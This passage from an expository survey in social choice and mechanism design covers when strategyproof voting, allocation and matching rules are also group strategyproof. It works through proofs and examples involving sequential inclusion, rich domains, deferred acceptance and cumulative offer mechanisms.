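$$\{w : z\,R_i\,w\} \subseteq \{w : y\,P_j\,w\}.$$

In words, $j$ strictly prefers $y$ to every alternative that $i$ finds no better than $z$. The profile satisfies sequential inclusion if, for every pair $y, z$, this relation is complete and acyclic. It is complete if $i \succsim j$ or $j \succsim i$ for any two agents in the set, and acyclic if there is no cycle of agents in which each ranks strictly above the next.

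If every profile in a domain satisfies sequential inclusion, every strategyproof rule on that domain is group strategyproof. The proof turns a coalition's manipulation into an individual's:

1. Suppose honest reports give $z$, and a joint lie gives $y$, which every member prefers. By sequential inclusion, some member $i$ has $i \succsim j$ for every other member $j$. Let her lie first, while the others are still honest, and call the new outcome $z'$.
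2. Since the rule is strategyproof, she finds $z'$ no better than $z$. By the inclusion, every other member finds $z'$ strictly worse than $y$.
3. The remaining members all prefer $y$ to $z'$, so the same step applies to them with $z'$ in place of $z$.
4. When only one member is still honest, she too finds the current outcome strictly worse than $y$. Her lie completes the joint lie and produces $y$, so she gains by lying alone, which contradicts strategyproofness.

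Single-peaked preferences pass the test. Suppose agents live at 0, 1 and 3, want a bus stop as close as possible, and so all prefer a stop at 2 to one at 5. For the agent at 0, the stops no better than 5 are those at 5 or above and those at −5 or below. For the agent at 1, the lower limit is −3, and for the agent at 3 it is 1. Each of these sets contains the one before, and none contains 2, so the agents can misreport in the order 0, 1, 3 in the proof. The sets are nested in this way for all single-peaked preferences, because each consists of $z$, everything farther from the agent's best point on the same side, and everything beyond some point on the other side.

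The theorem also covers composites outside Moulin's class. Suppose each of three districts takes the median of its three members' best points, and a council then takes the median of the three results. The outcome can depend on who lives in which district, so this rule need not treat all agents alike. By misreporting, an agent can only move her district's median away from her best point, which either leaves the council's median unchanged or moves it away from her best point too. The composite is therefore strategyproof, and by the theorem it is also group strategyproof.

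### Where separable preferences fail

In *Group strategy-proof social choice functions*, Barberà (2008) identifies the pair of outcomes that breaks the condition when two voters have separable preferences over two yes-or-no issues. These are the preferences of the two voters who traded votes over two proposals, here called A and B. Voter 1 ranks the results "only A", "neither", "both", "only B", and voter 2 ranks them "only B", "neither", "both", "only A".

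Let $y$ be "neither" and $z$ be "both". Both voters prefer $y$ to $z$. If voter 1 goes first and withdraws her support for A, only B passes. She finds this no better than "both", but it is voter 2's favourite outcome, so voter 2 no longer wants to help bring about "neither". The same problem arises if voter 2 goes first, because "only A" is voter 1's favourite. The chain of lies in the proof therefore stops after one step.

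Sequential inclusion is checked one preference profile at a time, so if a domain violates it, every larger domain does too. The domain of separable preferences violates it, and therefore so does the domain of all preferences. Yet individual and group strategyproofness coincide on the domain of all preferences. Adding preferences to a domain can thus break the equivalence and then restore it.

To cover the domain of all preferences, Barberà gives a weaker condition, indirect sequential inclusion. A profile may violate the original condition if, for each pair $y, z$, the agents who prefer $y$ to $z$ have other admissible preferences with three features:

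- each agent still prefers $y$ to $z$;
- each ranks $z$ strictly above every other outcome that she originally found no better than $z$;
- the altered profile satisfies sequential inclusion for $y$ and $z$.

If a strategyproof rule selects $z$ at the original profile, it still selects $z$ when an agent switches to such a preference. Suppose it selected some other outcome $w$. If she originally preferred $w$ to $z$, she could gain by reporting the new preference. Otherwise, her new preference ranks $z$ above $w$, and if it were her true preference, she could gain by reporting the old one.

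When all preferences are admissible, the altered preferences can put $y$ first and $z$ second. Suppose the members of a coalition with these preferences lie one at a time until the outcome is $y$. The member whose lie first makes the outcome $y$ gets her favourite by changing only her own report, which strategyproofness rules out.

Barberà also gives a partial converse. If the two properties coincide for every rule on a domain and on every domain inside it, then the domain satisfies sequential inclusion, at least when all agents have the same admissible preferences. The two voters show why. Suppose each voter may have either of their two rankings, and the rule is as follows:

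| | Voter 2 reports "only B" first | Voter 2 reports "only A" first |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 reports "only A" first | both | only A |
| Voter 1 reports "only B" first | only B | neither |

The rule is strategyproof because when the two reports agree, both voters get their reported favourite, and when they differ, a voter who changes her report gets the result she likes least. But if voter 1 honestly ranks "only A" first and voter 2 honestly ranks "only B" first, both proposals pass, and the voters can swap reports to get "neither", which both prefer. The same construction works whenever two agents with a common set of admissible preferences violate completeness.

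### Three possible outcomes or fewer

That construction always uses four different outcomes. Barberà shows that with at most three outcomes, every profile satisfies sequential inclusion, so every strategyproof rule is group strategyproof on any domain.

For a direct proof, suppose a coalition moves the outcome from $z$ to $y$, and let $t$ be the third outcome. The members who like $t$ at least as much as $y$ lie first, one at a time. They rank $z$ last, so any change in the outcome would be a gain for the member who caused it. By strategyproofness, the outcome therefore stays at $z$. The remaining members, who all like $y$ best, then lie one at a time. Whoever first brings about $y$ gains by lying alone, which contradicts strategyproofness.

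Two yes-or-no issues have four combined results, the smallest number at which a rule can be strategyproof without being group strategyproof. If a club deciding whether to buy a boat and a pier forbids one combination, such as buying both, any strategyproof rule that can produce each of the other three results is also group strategyproof. But separable preferences allow all six strict rankings of any three of the four results, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem the rule is a dictatorship. To guarantee group strategyproofness this way without a dictator, the club has to forbid two combinations, for instance by voting on the boat and the pier as a package.

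For larger numbers of outcomes, Barberà shows that if a rule has $k$ possible outcomes, depends only on preferences over them, and cannot be manipulated by any coalition of up to $k-2$ agents, then no larger coalition can manipulate it either. With four outcomes, a designer therefore has to check only single agents and pairs, even in a committee of a hundred.

### Rules with two outcomes

With only two possible outcomes, $x$ and $y$, many rules besides dictatorships are strategyproof, including majority votes, weighted votes and vetoes. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, characterize all such rules by two conditions, which apply as long as agents who remain indifferent between $x$ and $y$ do not change their reports. First, the choice must depend only on who prefers $x$ and who prefers $y$. Second,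 a rule that selects $x$ must still do so if support for $x$ grows or support for $y$ shrinks, and likewise with $x$ and $y$ exchanged.

Strong group strategyproofness is much harder to achieve if agents may be indifferent. Suppose two of five voters prefer $x$, one prefers $y$ and two are indifferent. Under a majority vote among those with a preference, $x$ wins. If the indifferent voters claim to prefer $y$, then $y$ wins by three votes to two, which helps the voter who prefers $y$ and leaves the indifferent voters no worse off.

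With at least three agents, each of whom may be indifferent, ruling out this kind of favour leaves the agents almost nothing to decide. If an agent could determine the result while others disagreed, then whenever she was indifferent she could do a favour to someone on the losing side. So while two agents disagree, no third agent's report can matter. Changing the report of one such third agent at a time can turn any disagreement into any other, so the rule must select the same outcome whenever anyone disagrees. For example, a club's rule could be to build a pier only if somebody wants it and nobody objects.

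### Rich domains

Le Breton and Zaporozhets instead obtain the equivalence by requiring the domain to contain enough preferences. They assume that all agents have the same admissible preferences and call the domain rich if it satisfies the following condition for all outcomes $x$ and $y$. If an admissible preference $R$ ranks $y$ strictly above $x$, and $y$ is the unique favourite under some admissible preference, then there is an admissible preference $R'$ that makes $y$ the unique favourite and ranks $x$ strictly above every other outcome that $R$ ranks no higher than $x$.

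The proof that strategyproofness implies group strategyproofness on a rich domain resembles the one for the domain of all preferences. If a coalition could gain by lying to move the outcome from $x$ to $y$, we could use richness to replace each member's preference with an $R'$ that ranks $y$ first, and the outcome would stay at $x$. One member could then obtain $y$ by lying alone, which contradicts strategyproofness.

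This argument requires $y$ to be somebody's possible favourite. Le Breton and Zaporozhets call a mechanism regular if every possible outcome is somebody's possible favourite. Their 2008 working paper omits regularity from the statement of the theorem, but the two-voter rule in the table shows that it is necessary. The domain there contains only two rankings, one with "only A" first and "only B" last, and the other with these two reversed. The domain is rich because there is never anything to raise to the top. The coalition succeeds because it moves the outcome to "neither", which is nobody's favourite.

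If every outcome is a possible favourite, a rich domain satisfies indirect sequential inclusion, since the preferences $R'$ have all the features that condition asks for. Richness and the original form of sequential inclusion, however, cover different cases:

- Agents on a line who care only about distance satisfy sequential inclusion because their preferences are single-peaked. Their domain is not rich. An agent at 0 prefers −2 to 5 and finds 5 as good as −5. Richness requires an agent whose favourite is −2 to prefer 5 to −5, but −5 is closer to her.
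- Single-peaked preferences on a star with tips A, B and C form a rich domain, as they do on every network without cycles. They violate sequential inclusion. Agents at B and C may both prefer the centre to A, while each finds the other's home even worse than A.

If a designer learns enough about the agents to rule out some preferences, a guarantee based on sequential inclusion still holds, but one based on richness may not. For example, if she learns that the agents on the star can have only the two rankings just described, a rule like the one in the table can be strategyproof even though the two agents can manipulate it together.

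A rich domain can be small. Suppose each agent is at one of ten stops on a one-way circular road and prefers stops that take less clockwise travel to reach. There are only ten possible preferences, one for each starting stop. The domain is still rich because moving a later stop $y$ to the top of a ranking sends the stops that were above it to the bottom, so for any stop $x$ ranked below $y$, everything that was below $x$ stays below it. Le Breton and Zaporozhets note that Kim and Roush had found strategyproof rules on this domain that are not dictatorships. By the equivalence, these rules are also group strategyproof.

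### Dividing a public budget

Le Breton and Zaporozhets use their theorem to study a group that divides a fixed budget among public goods. With two goods, say schools and roads, a division is a point on a line. Agents may like mixtures, meaning that for any division, the divisions an agent finds at least as good form a strictly convex set. In that case their preferences are single-peaked, and choosing the median of their favorite divisions works well.

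With three goods, taking the median for each good separately may not use up the budget. If three people each want to spend 60% on a different good and 20% on each of the others, every median is 20%, so 40% of the money remains unspent.

Preferences over mixtures of three goods form a rich domain. If an agent prefers $y$ to $x$, one can draw a smaller strictly convex set around $y$ that touches $x$ and otherwise lies strictly inside the set of mixtures she found at least as good as $x$, and use it to define the new preference. Every strategyproof rule is therefore group strategyproof. This is also true when agents judge mixtures only by their straight-line distance from an ideal one. Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton had earlier shown that only dictatorships are then strategyproof if every mixture is possible, and Le Breton and Zaporozhets show that the dictator on this smaller domain must also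 be the dictator on the larger one.

They write out the proof for two people and three goods and state the conclusion for larger numbers. Zhou had proved a slightly stronger theorem in 1991, which does not require every division to be possible. Individual and group strategyproofness are equivalent in this application because individual strategyproofness is already so demanding that no rule with more than one influential agent satisfies it.

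### Single-dipped preferences

Everybody wants a facility such as a landfill to be far away. An agent then has single-dipped preferences, meaning that one point on the line is worst for her and she likes an outcome better the further it is from that point in either direction. Barberà finds that these preferences also satisfy sequential inclusion, so individual and group strategyproofness coincide for them and for every subset of them.

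Berga, Moreno and Barberà prove in *Domains, Ranges and Strategy-Proofness* that strategyproof rules can have at most two outcomes when all single-dipped preferences are admissible. For instance, a town could vote on which end of the main road should get the landfill. If the designer can exclude some single-dipped preferences, strategyproof rules can have more outcomes, and these rules are also group strategyproof because smaller domains inherit sequential inclusion.

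A dog park may attract some residents and repel others. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) characterizes the strategyproof rules for such a mixed population, which work in two steps. First, the agents with single-peaked preferences report their best points, which narrows the choice to one possible outcome or two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the agents with single-dipped preferences report their worst points, and all the reports together decide between the two. All of these rules are group strategyproof, even though they are assembled in sequence and different agents influence different steps.

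### Preference reversal

One can also prove group strategyproofness by comparing whole profiles instead of looking for profitable lies. Preference reversal, a property Eliaz introduced in 2004, requires that if a rule selects $x$ at one profile and $y$ at another, at least one agent prefers $x$ to $y$ at the first profile and $y$ to $x$ at the second.

Berga and Moreno (2020), in *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*, prove that preference reversal implies group strategyproofness on every domain. Suppose a coalition's lie changes the outcome from $x$ to $y$. The property requires that somebody's reported preference between the two reversed, and only members of the coalition changed their reports. So some member truly preferred $x$ to $y$ and did not gain from the lie.

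With at most three possible outcomes, the two properties are equivalent, but with four a rule may be group strategyproof and still violate preference reversal. Here is Berga and Moreno's example, with agent 2's two rankings exchanged because in their manuscript she could gain by lying:

| | Agent 2 ranks $z, y, x, w$ | Agent 2 ranks $y, z, w, x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 ranks $x, w, z, y$ | $x$ | $w$ |
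| Agent 1 ranks $z, x, y, w$ | $z$ | $y$ |

No agent or pair can gain by lying. But if both agents' preferences change from those at the top left to those at the bottom right, the outcome changes from $x$ to $y$, although in both cases agent 1 prefers $x$ to $y$ and agent 2 prefers $y$ to $x$.

Rao, Basile and Rao (2021), in *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*, allow ties and derive preference reversal directly from individual strategyproofness on domains they call complete. Suppose a rule selects $a$ at one profile and $b$ at another. If an agent's preferences do not reverse between the two profiles, a complete domain contains a single preference that she could have at both without changing either outcome. This preference ranks $a$ strictly above every other alternative she found no better than $a$ at the first profile, and $b$ strictly above every other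 alternative she found no better than $b$ at the second.

We now replace the agents' preferences in this way one by one. If nobody's preferences reversed, the two profiles would become identical while their outcomes still differed, which is impossible, so someone's preferences must have reversed. The set of all single-peaked preferences and the set of all preferences are both complete, so this argument proves the equivalence on both domains without listing their strategyproof rules.

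### Very large populations

All these proofs change one agent's report at a time, so they require a finite number of agents. Economists often model a population of millions as a continuum, in which no single report affects the outcome. Hellwig estimates that in a population of a million, the chance that one person's report affects the outcome is about one in a thousand. In a continuum that chance is zero, so every rule that treats all agents alike is strategyproof.

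Such a rule can be absurd. Suppose a country sets defence spending, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 10 minus the median of the levels people say they want. If everyone wants 8, honest reports give 2, and nobody can change this alone. If everyone reports 2, spending rises to 8. In a small group, the rule isn't even individually strategyproof. If three people want 2, 5 and 8, honest reports give 5, but the person who wants 8 can raise the outcome to 7 by reporting 3.

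Hellwig therefore requires group strategyproofness directly and shows which rules satisfy it when preferences are single-peaked. Apart from details about ties, each rule is a series of votes on whether to move up one level, starting from the lowest level and stopping at the first vote that fails to reach its threshold. Suppose the levels are 0, 10, 20 and 30, and moving up requires 30%, then 50%, then 70% of the population. If 80% want more than 0, 60% want more than 10 and 40% want more than 20, the outcome is 20.

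Each of these votes resists coalitions on its own, but the sequence does so only if the thresholds never fall from one step to the next. Suppose the levels are 0, 10 and 20, with thresholds of 60% and then 30%. Half the people want 20, and the other half want 10 but prefer 0 to 20. If everyone is honest, all support the move to 10 and half support the move to 20, so the outcome is 20. If those who want 10 claim to want 0 instead, the first vote fails and the outcome is 0, which they prefer to 20.

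Rising thresholds correspond to Moulin's phantom voters. In the example with four levels, the phantom population is as large as the real one and has 30% of its best points at 0, 20% at 10, 20% at 20 and 30% at 30. The median of the combined population is again 20. Moulin derived such medians from individual strategyproofness alone, but with a continuum of voters the derivation needs the requirement on coalitions.

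## When the two properties coincide in allocation and matching

When agents share one outcome, restricting their preferences can make every strategyproof rule group strategyproof. Such restrictions help less when each agent gets her own object and cares only about that object. The tea rule is strategyproof for all such preferences, yet two agents can manipulate it together because each can change the other's result without affecting her own. Work on allocation therefore usually puts the extra condition on the rule instead, most often nonbossiness, which excludes this kind of influence.

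### Three equivalent conditions

Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, study agents who may rank objects in any strict order. Any constraint may limit the feasible allocations. For example, no two agents can have the same house, and a school has only so many seats. In this setting, as earlier authors had found for particular markets, three properties of a rule are equivalent:

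- It is strongly group strategyproof.
- It is strategyproof and nonbossy.
- It is Maskin monotonic.

Maskin monotonicity concerns changes in preferences that never count against the chosen allocation. Suppose the rule selects the allocation $a$ at the profile $R$, and preferences then change to $R'$ in such a way that every object an agent ranked below her own stays below it. A Maskin monotonic rule must still select $a$:

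$$\{x : a_i\,P_i\,x\} \subseteq \{x : a_i\,P'_i\,x\}\ \text{for all } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(R') = f(R) = a.$$

A strongly group strategyproof rule must be nonbossy. Suppose agent 1 has two reports that give her the same object but give agent 2 different ones, one of which agent 2 strictly prefers. If agent 1's true report gives agent 2 the worse object, agent 1 can help agent 2 by making the other report and still get the same object.

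For the converse, take a strategyproof and nonbossy rule. Suppose honest reports give the allocation $a$, and a coalition's joint lie gives $b$, which leaves no member worse off. For each member $i$, consider a new ranking with $b_i$ first and $a_i$ second.

1. Start from the truth and let the members switch to their new rankings one at a time. If $b_i$ differs from $a_i$, member $i$ truly prefers it, so it cannot be on her menu. The best item on her menu under the new ranking is therefore still $a_i$, and she keeps it. Since the rule is nonbossy, everyone else's object stays the same too. After all the members have switched, the allocation is still $a$.
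2. Now start from the lie and let the members switch to the same new rankings one at a time. Member $i$ already has $b_i$, which tops her new ranking, so she keeps it, and again nobody else's object changes. The allocation is still $b$.

Both routes end with the same reports, so $a$ and $b$ must be the same allocation, and the lie achieved nothing.

The first step relies on strict preferences. If a member were indifferent between $a_i$ and $b_i$, both could be on her menu, and she would then receive $b_i$ by reporting the new ranking. The proof also requires the domain to contain the new rankings, so for any two objects, some admissible ranking must put the first on top and the second right below it.

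That second requirement explains why coalitions can manipulate separate votes on a boat and a pier. If no voter is indifferent between two results, any rule for a shared outcome is nonbossy, because a voter cannot change the others' result without changing her own. But a separable ranking that puts "neither" first must put "both" last, not second. The new rankings that the proof requires are therefore unavailable for the lie that two vote traders use. Trading houses and cars separately is also strategyproof and nonbossy, but coalitions can manipulate it for the same reason.

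Maskin monotonicity shortens the proof because all the members can switch at once. Their new rankings put nothing new above $a_i$, so the allocation stays at $a$. The rankings also put $b_i$ on top, so the allocation also stays at $b$. Conversely, a strategyproof and nonbossy rule is Maskin monotonic. If preferences change in the way described, one agent at a time, the object of the agent who changes remains the best on her menu, and nobody else's object changes.

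A footnote in Root and Ahn also equates weak group strategyproofness with individual strategyproofness in this setting. The tea rule is a counterexample. It fits the setting if the objects are "prize", "no prize", "tea" and "coffee", and only the first two are feasible.

### Why pairs are enough

A violation of nonbossiness needs only two agents, one who changes her report and another whose object changes. A rule is therefore strongly group strategyproof if no single agent or pair of agents can manipulate it. Alva proved this for a broad class of preference domains. With a hundred agents, a designer has 4,950 pairs to consider instead of about $10^{30}$ coalitions.

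Ruling out manipulation by pairs does not guarantee weak group strategyproofness. Suppose three agents sit in a circle, and each gets a prize if and only if the agent on her left reports liking tea. If all three like coffee, nobody wins when they report honestly, but everyone wins if they all report tea. No pair can manipulate so that both members strictly gain, because at least one member's prize depends on the third agent's report. A pair can still violate strong group strategyproofness, since an agent can help her neighbour without affecting her own outcome.

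Root and Ahn use the result on pairs to break a rule for many agents into rules for two. Fixing the reports of all but two agents turns the original rule into a rule for those two. The original rule is strongly group strategyproof if and only if every two-agent rule obtained this way is.

The protection these components have against manipulation carries over to the whole mechanism because each component determines everything its two agents receive. If one agent can help another by misreporting, this can be seen in the component for that pair. A vote on a single issue determines only part of each voter's result, so the gain from trading votes can't be seen in any single component.

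### What two agents can do

In an efficient two-agent rule, each agent names her favourite object. If the two favourites are compatible, each agent gets hers. If not, one agent, the "local dictator", gets her favourite, and the other chooses the best object compatible with it. The designer may appoint different local dictators for different incompatible pairs of favourites, but two such pairs must have the same local dictator if one agent's favourite is the same in both.

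One of Root and Ahn's examples shows how an agent can gain by lying when its own report affects who the local dictator is. An economics department and a business school recruit from two senior candidates, $a$ and $b$, and two junior ones, $c$ and $d$. They cannot hire the same person, and the provost requires at least one of them to hire a junior. Suppose the department were the local dictator when both want $a$, but the school were the local dictator when the department wants $a$ and the school wants $b$. Let the school rank the candidates $a, b, c, d$ and the department want $a$. If the school is honest, the department gets $a$, so the school must hire a junior and gets $c$. If the school claims to like $b$ best, it becomes the local dictator and gets $b$, which it prefers to $c$.

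Whoever wins one conflict over the senior candidates must therefore win every such conflict. The designer can still decide separately who wins when both want $c$ and who wins when both want $d$. These three binary choices give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ rules, all strategyproof and efficient.

The same method shows how much freedom the designer has under other constraints. With four houses, the agents conflict only when both want the same house, and no two of these conflicts are linked. The designer can choose either agent as the winner for each house, so there are 16 possible rules. In effect, she assigns each house to an owner and lets the agents trade. When two agents must share one outcome and there are at least three outcomes, every disagreement is linked to every other, so one agent wins them all. This is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for two agents. With only two outcomes, $x$ and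 $y$, the two possible disagreements are not linked, so a rule can let either agent insist on $x$.

The designer has very little freedom if agents may receive two or more objects each and rank bundles in any way. Suppose both agents want bundles containing the object $x$ in one conflict, and both want bundles containing $y$ in another. Changing one agent's request at a time can lead from the first conflict to the second through the case where both ask for exactly $x$ and $y$, and the requests conflict at every step. The same agent must therefore win both conflicts and, by the same reasoning, every other conflict.

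With more agents, a designer cannot choose the two-agent rules independently and expect them to fit together, so the theorem is more useful for ruling out rules than for constructing them. Root and Ahn prove that when agents may receive two or more objects, or must be paired as roommates, the only efficient and strongly group strategyproof rules are sequential dictatorships, in which agents choose one after another and earlier choices may determine who goes next. Under such a rule, two people who want to room together may be separated because an earlier chooser can take one of them.

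### Assembling group strategyproof allocation rules

Sequential dictatorships are group strategyproof because the order of choosing depends only on what earlier agents took. In the rule that let agent 1's ranking of the remaining houses determine the next chooser, she could help another agent without changing her own house.

Maskin monotonicity extends this to larger components. Suppose a rule deals with groups of agents one after another, and each agent takes part only once. Each group has its own strongly group strategyproof rule, which may depend on what earlier groups received but not otherwise on their reports. Now suppose preferences change, but no object rises above the one an agent received in that agent's ranking. The first group receives the same objects, so the same rule applies to the second group, which also receives the same objects, and so on. The combined rule is therefore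 Maskin monotonic, and so strongly group strategyproof.

Root and Ahn construct a school-choice rule in which students choose in a fixed order until two are left. If exactly one seat then remains at each of two schools, a two-agent rule allocates the seats, giving each of the last two students a claim to one of them. Otherwise these two choose in order as before. The reports determine which component applies, as in the bus stop example, but only through the seats that the earlier students took.

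Top trading cycles is Maskin monotonic for a similar reason. An agent who trades gets her favourite among the remaining houses. If no house rises above it in her ranking, it remains her favourite among them, so the same cycles can trade in the same order. Some cycles may form sooner, but the allocation does not change, because a cycle stays in place until its members trade.

Pápai's hierarchical exchange rules, introduced in 2000, combine trading with inheritance. An agent may start with several houses or none. Owners trade as in top trading cycles, and when an agent leaves with one house, any others she owned pass to the remaining agents. Suppose agent 1 owns $a$ and $b$, agent 2 owns $c$, and agent 3 owns nothing. If agent 1 wants $c$ and agent 2 wants $a$, they trade, and agent 3 inherits $b$. With more agents, the heir to a house may depend on which houses its previous owners took, but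 not on how they ranked the rest. Serial dictatorship is the special case in which one agent owns every house and leaves those she does not take to a single heir, who does the same.

All hierarchical exchange rules are efficient and strongly group strategyproof. Later research completed the list of such rules for houses by adding a few variants, including some with "brokers", who, roughly speaking, can trade a house away but cannot keep it.

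A different kind of rule is needed when a manager must assign every task to at least one worker and workers may share tasks. Root and Ahn show that under an efficient and strongly group strategyproof rule, all workers get their favourite sets of tasks if those sets together cover every task. If they don't, a single worker must compromise by choosing a set that includes every task the others have left out. Which worker compromises may depend on what the others ask for, so there need not be a dictator. But if she alone changes her request and some task is still uncovered, she must remain the one who compromises. Otherwise she could make a colleague compromise instead by asking for a slightly different set.

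*Local Priority Mechanisms* (Root and Ahn, 2023) turns this idea into a procedure for any constraint. The procedure starts by giving everyone her favourite object. If the result is infeasible, one or more "local compromisers", designated in advance for that allocation, move to their next choices, and this repeats until the allocation is feasible. The designer must choose the local compromisers so that the procedure always finds a feasible allocation.

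Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are local priority mechanisms. Deferred acceptance for assigning students to schools is also one, but it is not strongly group strategyproof. A local priority mechanism is strongly group strategyproof exactly when it is Maskin monotonic.

### Deferred acceptance

Many school districts use deferred acceptance. Each student applies to her favourite school. A school that receives more applications than it has seats keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. Acceptances are provisional until the applications stop, so a school may later drop a student it has kept. If the schools' priorities are fixed and only students report preferences, the rule is strategyproof.

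Suppose schools A and B have one seat each, and school C has room for everyone. At A, student 1 has the highest priority, followed by student 3 and then student 2. At B, student 2 has priority over student 1. Student 1 prefers B to A to C, student 2 prefers A to B to C, and student 3 prefers A to C to B.

If everyone is honest, student 1 applies to B, and students 2 and 3 apply to A, which keeps student 3 and rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to B and displaces student 1, who applies to A and displaces student 3. The final assignment is A for student 1, B for student 2 and C for student 3. If student 3 instead applies to C first, she still gets C, but students 1 and 2 both get their first choices.

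Deferred acceptance is thus bossy and not strongly group strategyproof. Student 3 gains nothing by honestly applying to A, but her application prevents the other two from getting their first choices. This happens because the priorities contain a cycle, in which A ranks student 1 above student 3 and student 3 above student 2, while B ranks student 2 above student 1. Ergin showed in 2002 that deferred acceptance is strongly group strategyproof only if the priorities contain no cycles of this kind. Priorities in practice rarely meet this condition.

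But student 3 gains nothing by helping, and Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981 that no coalition of applicants can lie so that all its members gain. An adaptation of the proof for nonbossy rules shows why. Suppose a joint lie gives each member $i$ a school $b_i$ that she prefers to her honest assignment $a_i$. Let each member instead report her true ranking with only $b_i$ moved to the top.

1. Start from the truth and let the members switch one at a time. Each member's new ranking has the same schools above $a_i$ as her true one, in a different order. By strategyproofness, the new order does not get her into any of them, so she makes the same applications as before. The order of applications does not affect the final assignment, so nobody's school changes.
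2. Now start from the lie and let all the members switch together. Each now applies first to $b_i$, which accepted her before. No student makes an application that she did not make before, so competition for $b_i$ has not increased, and it keeps her.

The same reports would give each member both $a_i$ and $b_i$, which is impossible. The first step requires only that a student cannot affect others by reordering the schools above her assignment. Deferred acceptance has this limited form of nonbossiness. Student 3 could help the others only by moving A from above her assignment to below it.

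### A general theorem for private goods

Berga, Moreno and Barberà, in *Group Strategy-Proofness in Private Good Economies* (2016), find that the same structure underlies matching, auctions, cost sharing, house allocation and the division of a good. They prove that a strategyproof rule is weakly group strategyproof if the domain is rich enough and the rule satisfies two conditions:

- Respectfulness is a limited form of nonbossiness. For certain changes in her report, an agent who remains as well off as before must also leave everyone else as well off as before.
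- Joint monotonicity requires, roughly, that if several agents together move what they are getting up in their rankings, none of them ends up with something worse.

The first and second steps of the proof for deferred acceptance used the first and second conditions, respectively. Richness ensures that the rankings connecting the true report to the false one are admissible.

The tea rule is not respectful, because an agent can change the other agent's prize by reordering two drinks she will never be served. The second-price auction is bossy, since a losing bid sets the winner's price, but it is still weakly group strategyproof, which shows why respectfulness covers only certain changes.

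*Group-Strategy-Proofness In Private-Good Economies: Revisited*, a later paper, reaches the same conclusion from different conditions, based on a new interpretation of bossiness. Neither set of conditions implies the other, but the newer set covers all the rules that Berga and colleagues considered, plus a family of generalized priority rules. The 2016 conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

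A stronger form of respectfulness gives strong group strategyproofness. In *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models*, Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2021) apply it whenever an agent's new ranking raises the current outcome or leaves its position unchanged, and they require the whole outcome, not only everyone's welfare, to stay the same. On domains they call partially knit, every strategyproof rule that satisfies this condition is strongly group strategyproof. Partial knitness roughly requires that the true profile and the misreported one can both be changed into a common profile without ever lowering the outcome each started with. Deferred acceptance violates the stronger respectfulness condition, because student 3 raised C in her ranking and kept it but changed the other two students' assignments.

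### When both sides report

Employers, unlike schools with fixed priorities, can misreport their preferences. Suppose two firms have one job each. Worker 1 prefers firm A and worker 2 prefers firm B, but firm A prefers worker 2 and firm B prefers worker 1. If the workers apply and everyone is honest, both workers get their favourite firms. If firm A pretends that worker 1 is unacceptable, worker 1 applies to firm B, which drops worker 2, who then applies to firm A. Firm A's lie alone gets both firms their favourite workers.

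Here deferred acceptance is not even individually strategyproof, and Roth proved in 1982 that no stable rule can be individually strategyproof when all preferences are possible. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner, and no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current partners.

*Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* finds that the coalitions that can manipulate deferred acceptance when workers apply consist entirely of firms. After a successful manipulation, no firm in the market is worse off, no worker is better off, and the same workers and firms remain unmatched. An unmatched firm therefore never gains by joining such a coalition.

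The paper's main theorem assumes that preferences on at least one side are rich. For any two partners, each agent on that side must have an admissible ranking that places those two first and second, and similar conditions apply to staying unmatched. Under this assumption, a stable rule is individually strategyproof if and only if it is weakly group strategyproof, even against coalitions that include both workers and firms. The proof shows that any stable and strategyproof rule is deferred acceptance, so only that rule needs checking for weak group strategyproofness.

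If both sides have rich preferences, no stable rule is strategyproof, so the theorem applies to none. It is useful when one side's preferences are restricted. For example, workers might rank firms in any way, while each firm finds every worker acceptable and ranks them by experience, either most or least experienced first. A firm's favourite among any three workers then determines how it ranks the other two. Alcalde and Barberà showed that deferred acceptance with workers applying is strategyproof under this kind of restriction, and by the theorem it is also group strategyproof. The equivalence does not extend to markets where a firm can hire several workers.

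The 2016 theorem on private goods does not imply this result. Its richness condition is different, and in matching it assumes strategyproofness only for one side of the market.

### Contracts with different terms

A job may come with different hours or salaries, so an applicant and an employer could sign any of several contracts. The cumulative offer mechanism adapts deferred acceptance to this situation. An applicant without a contract offers her favourite contract among those she has not yet offered. The employer then chooses the best combination from all the offers it has received, including ones it rejected earlier. The process ends when every applicant has a contract or has no acceptable ones left to offer.

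Hirata and Kasuya (2026), in *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism*, ask when individual strategyproofness of the cumulative offer mechanism implies weak group strategyproofness. Their condition requires that whenever one sequence of offers that could arise contains all the offers in another, the employer rejects in the first everything it rejects in the second. An older, weaker condition requires this only between later and earlier stages of the same sequence.

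One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose a clinic can hire applicant 1 for days only, and applicants 2 and 3 for either days or nights. Its favourite team has applicant 1 on days and the other two on nights. Its next choices, in order, are:

1. applicant 1 on days with applicant 3 on nights;
2. applicant 2 on nights with applicant 3 on days;
3. applicants 1 and 2 on days.

The clinic ranks any other pair below these and accepts no other team of three. Applicant 2 prefers nights, and applicant 3 prefers days. If everyone is honest, the clinic receives their first offers, hires applicants 2 and 3, and rejects applicant 1.

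Suppose applicant 2 claims to prefer days. The clinic provisionally hires applicants 1 and 2 for days. Applicant 3 then offers to work nights and displaces applicant 2. Applicant 2 then offers to work nights too, and the clinic hires its favourite team. Applicant 2 ends up on nights, as she would have if she had been honest, but her extra offer to work days has got applicant 1 a job and moved applicant 3 to nights. In deferred acceptance, an unsuccessful extra application can never help another applicant.

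Hirata and Kasuya prove that the stronger condition rules this out. Applicants who drop contracts they were not getting never hurt anyone when the condition holds, but sometimes do when it fails. They also prove that under the stronger condition, the mechanism is weakly group strategyproof if and only if it is individually strategyproof. Kasuya had shown in 2021 that under the weaker condition, a coalition can manipulate the mechanism even when it is individually strategyproof.

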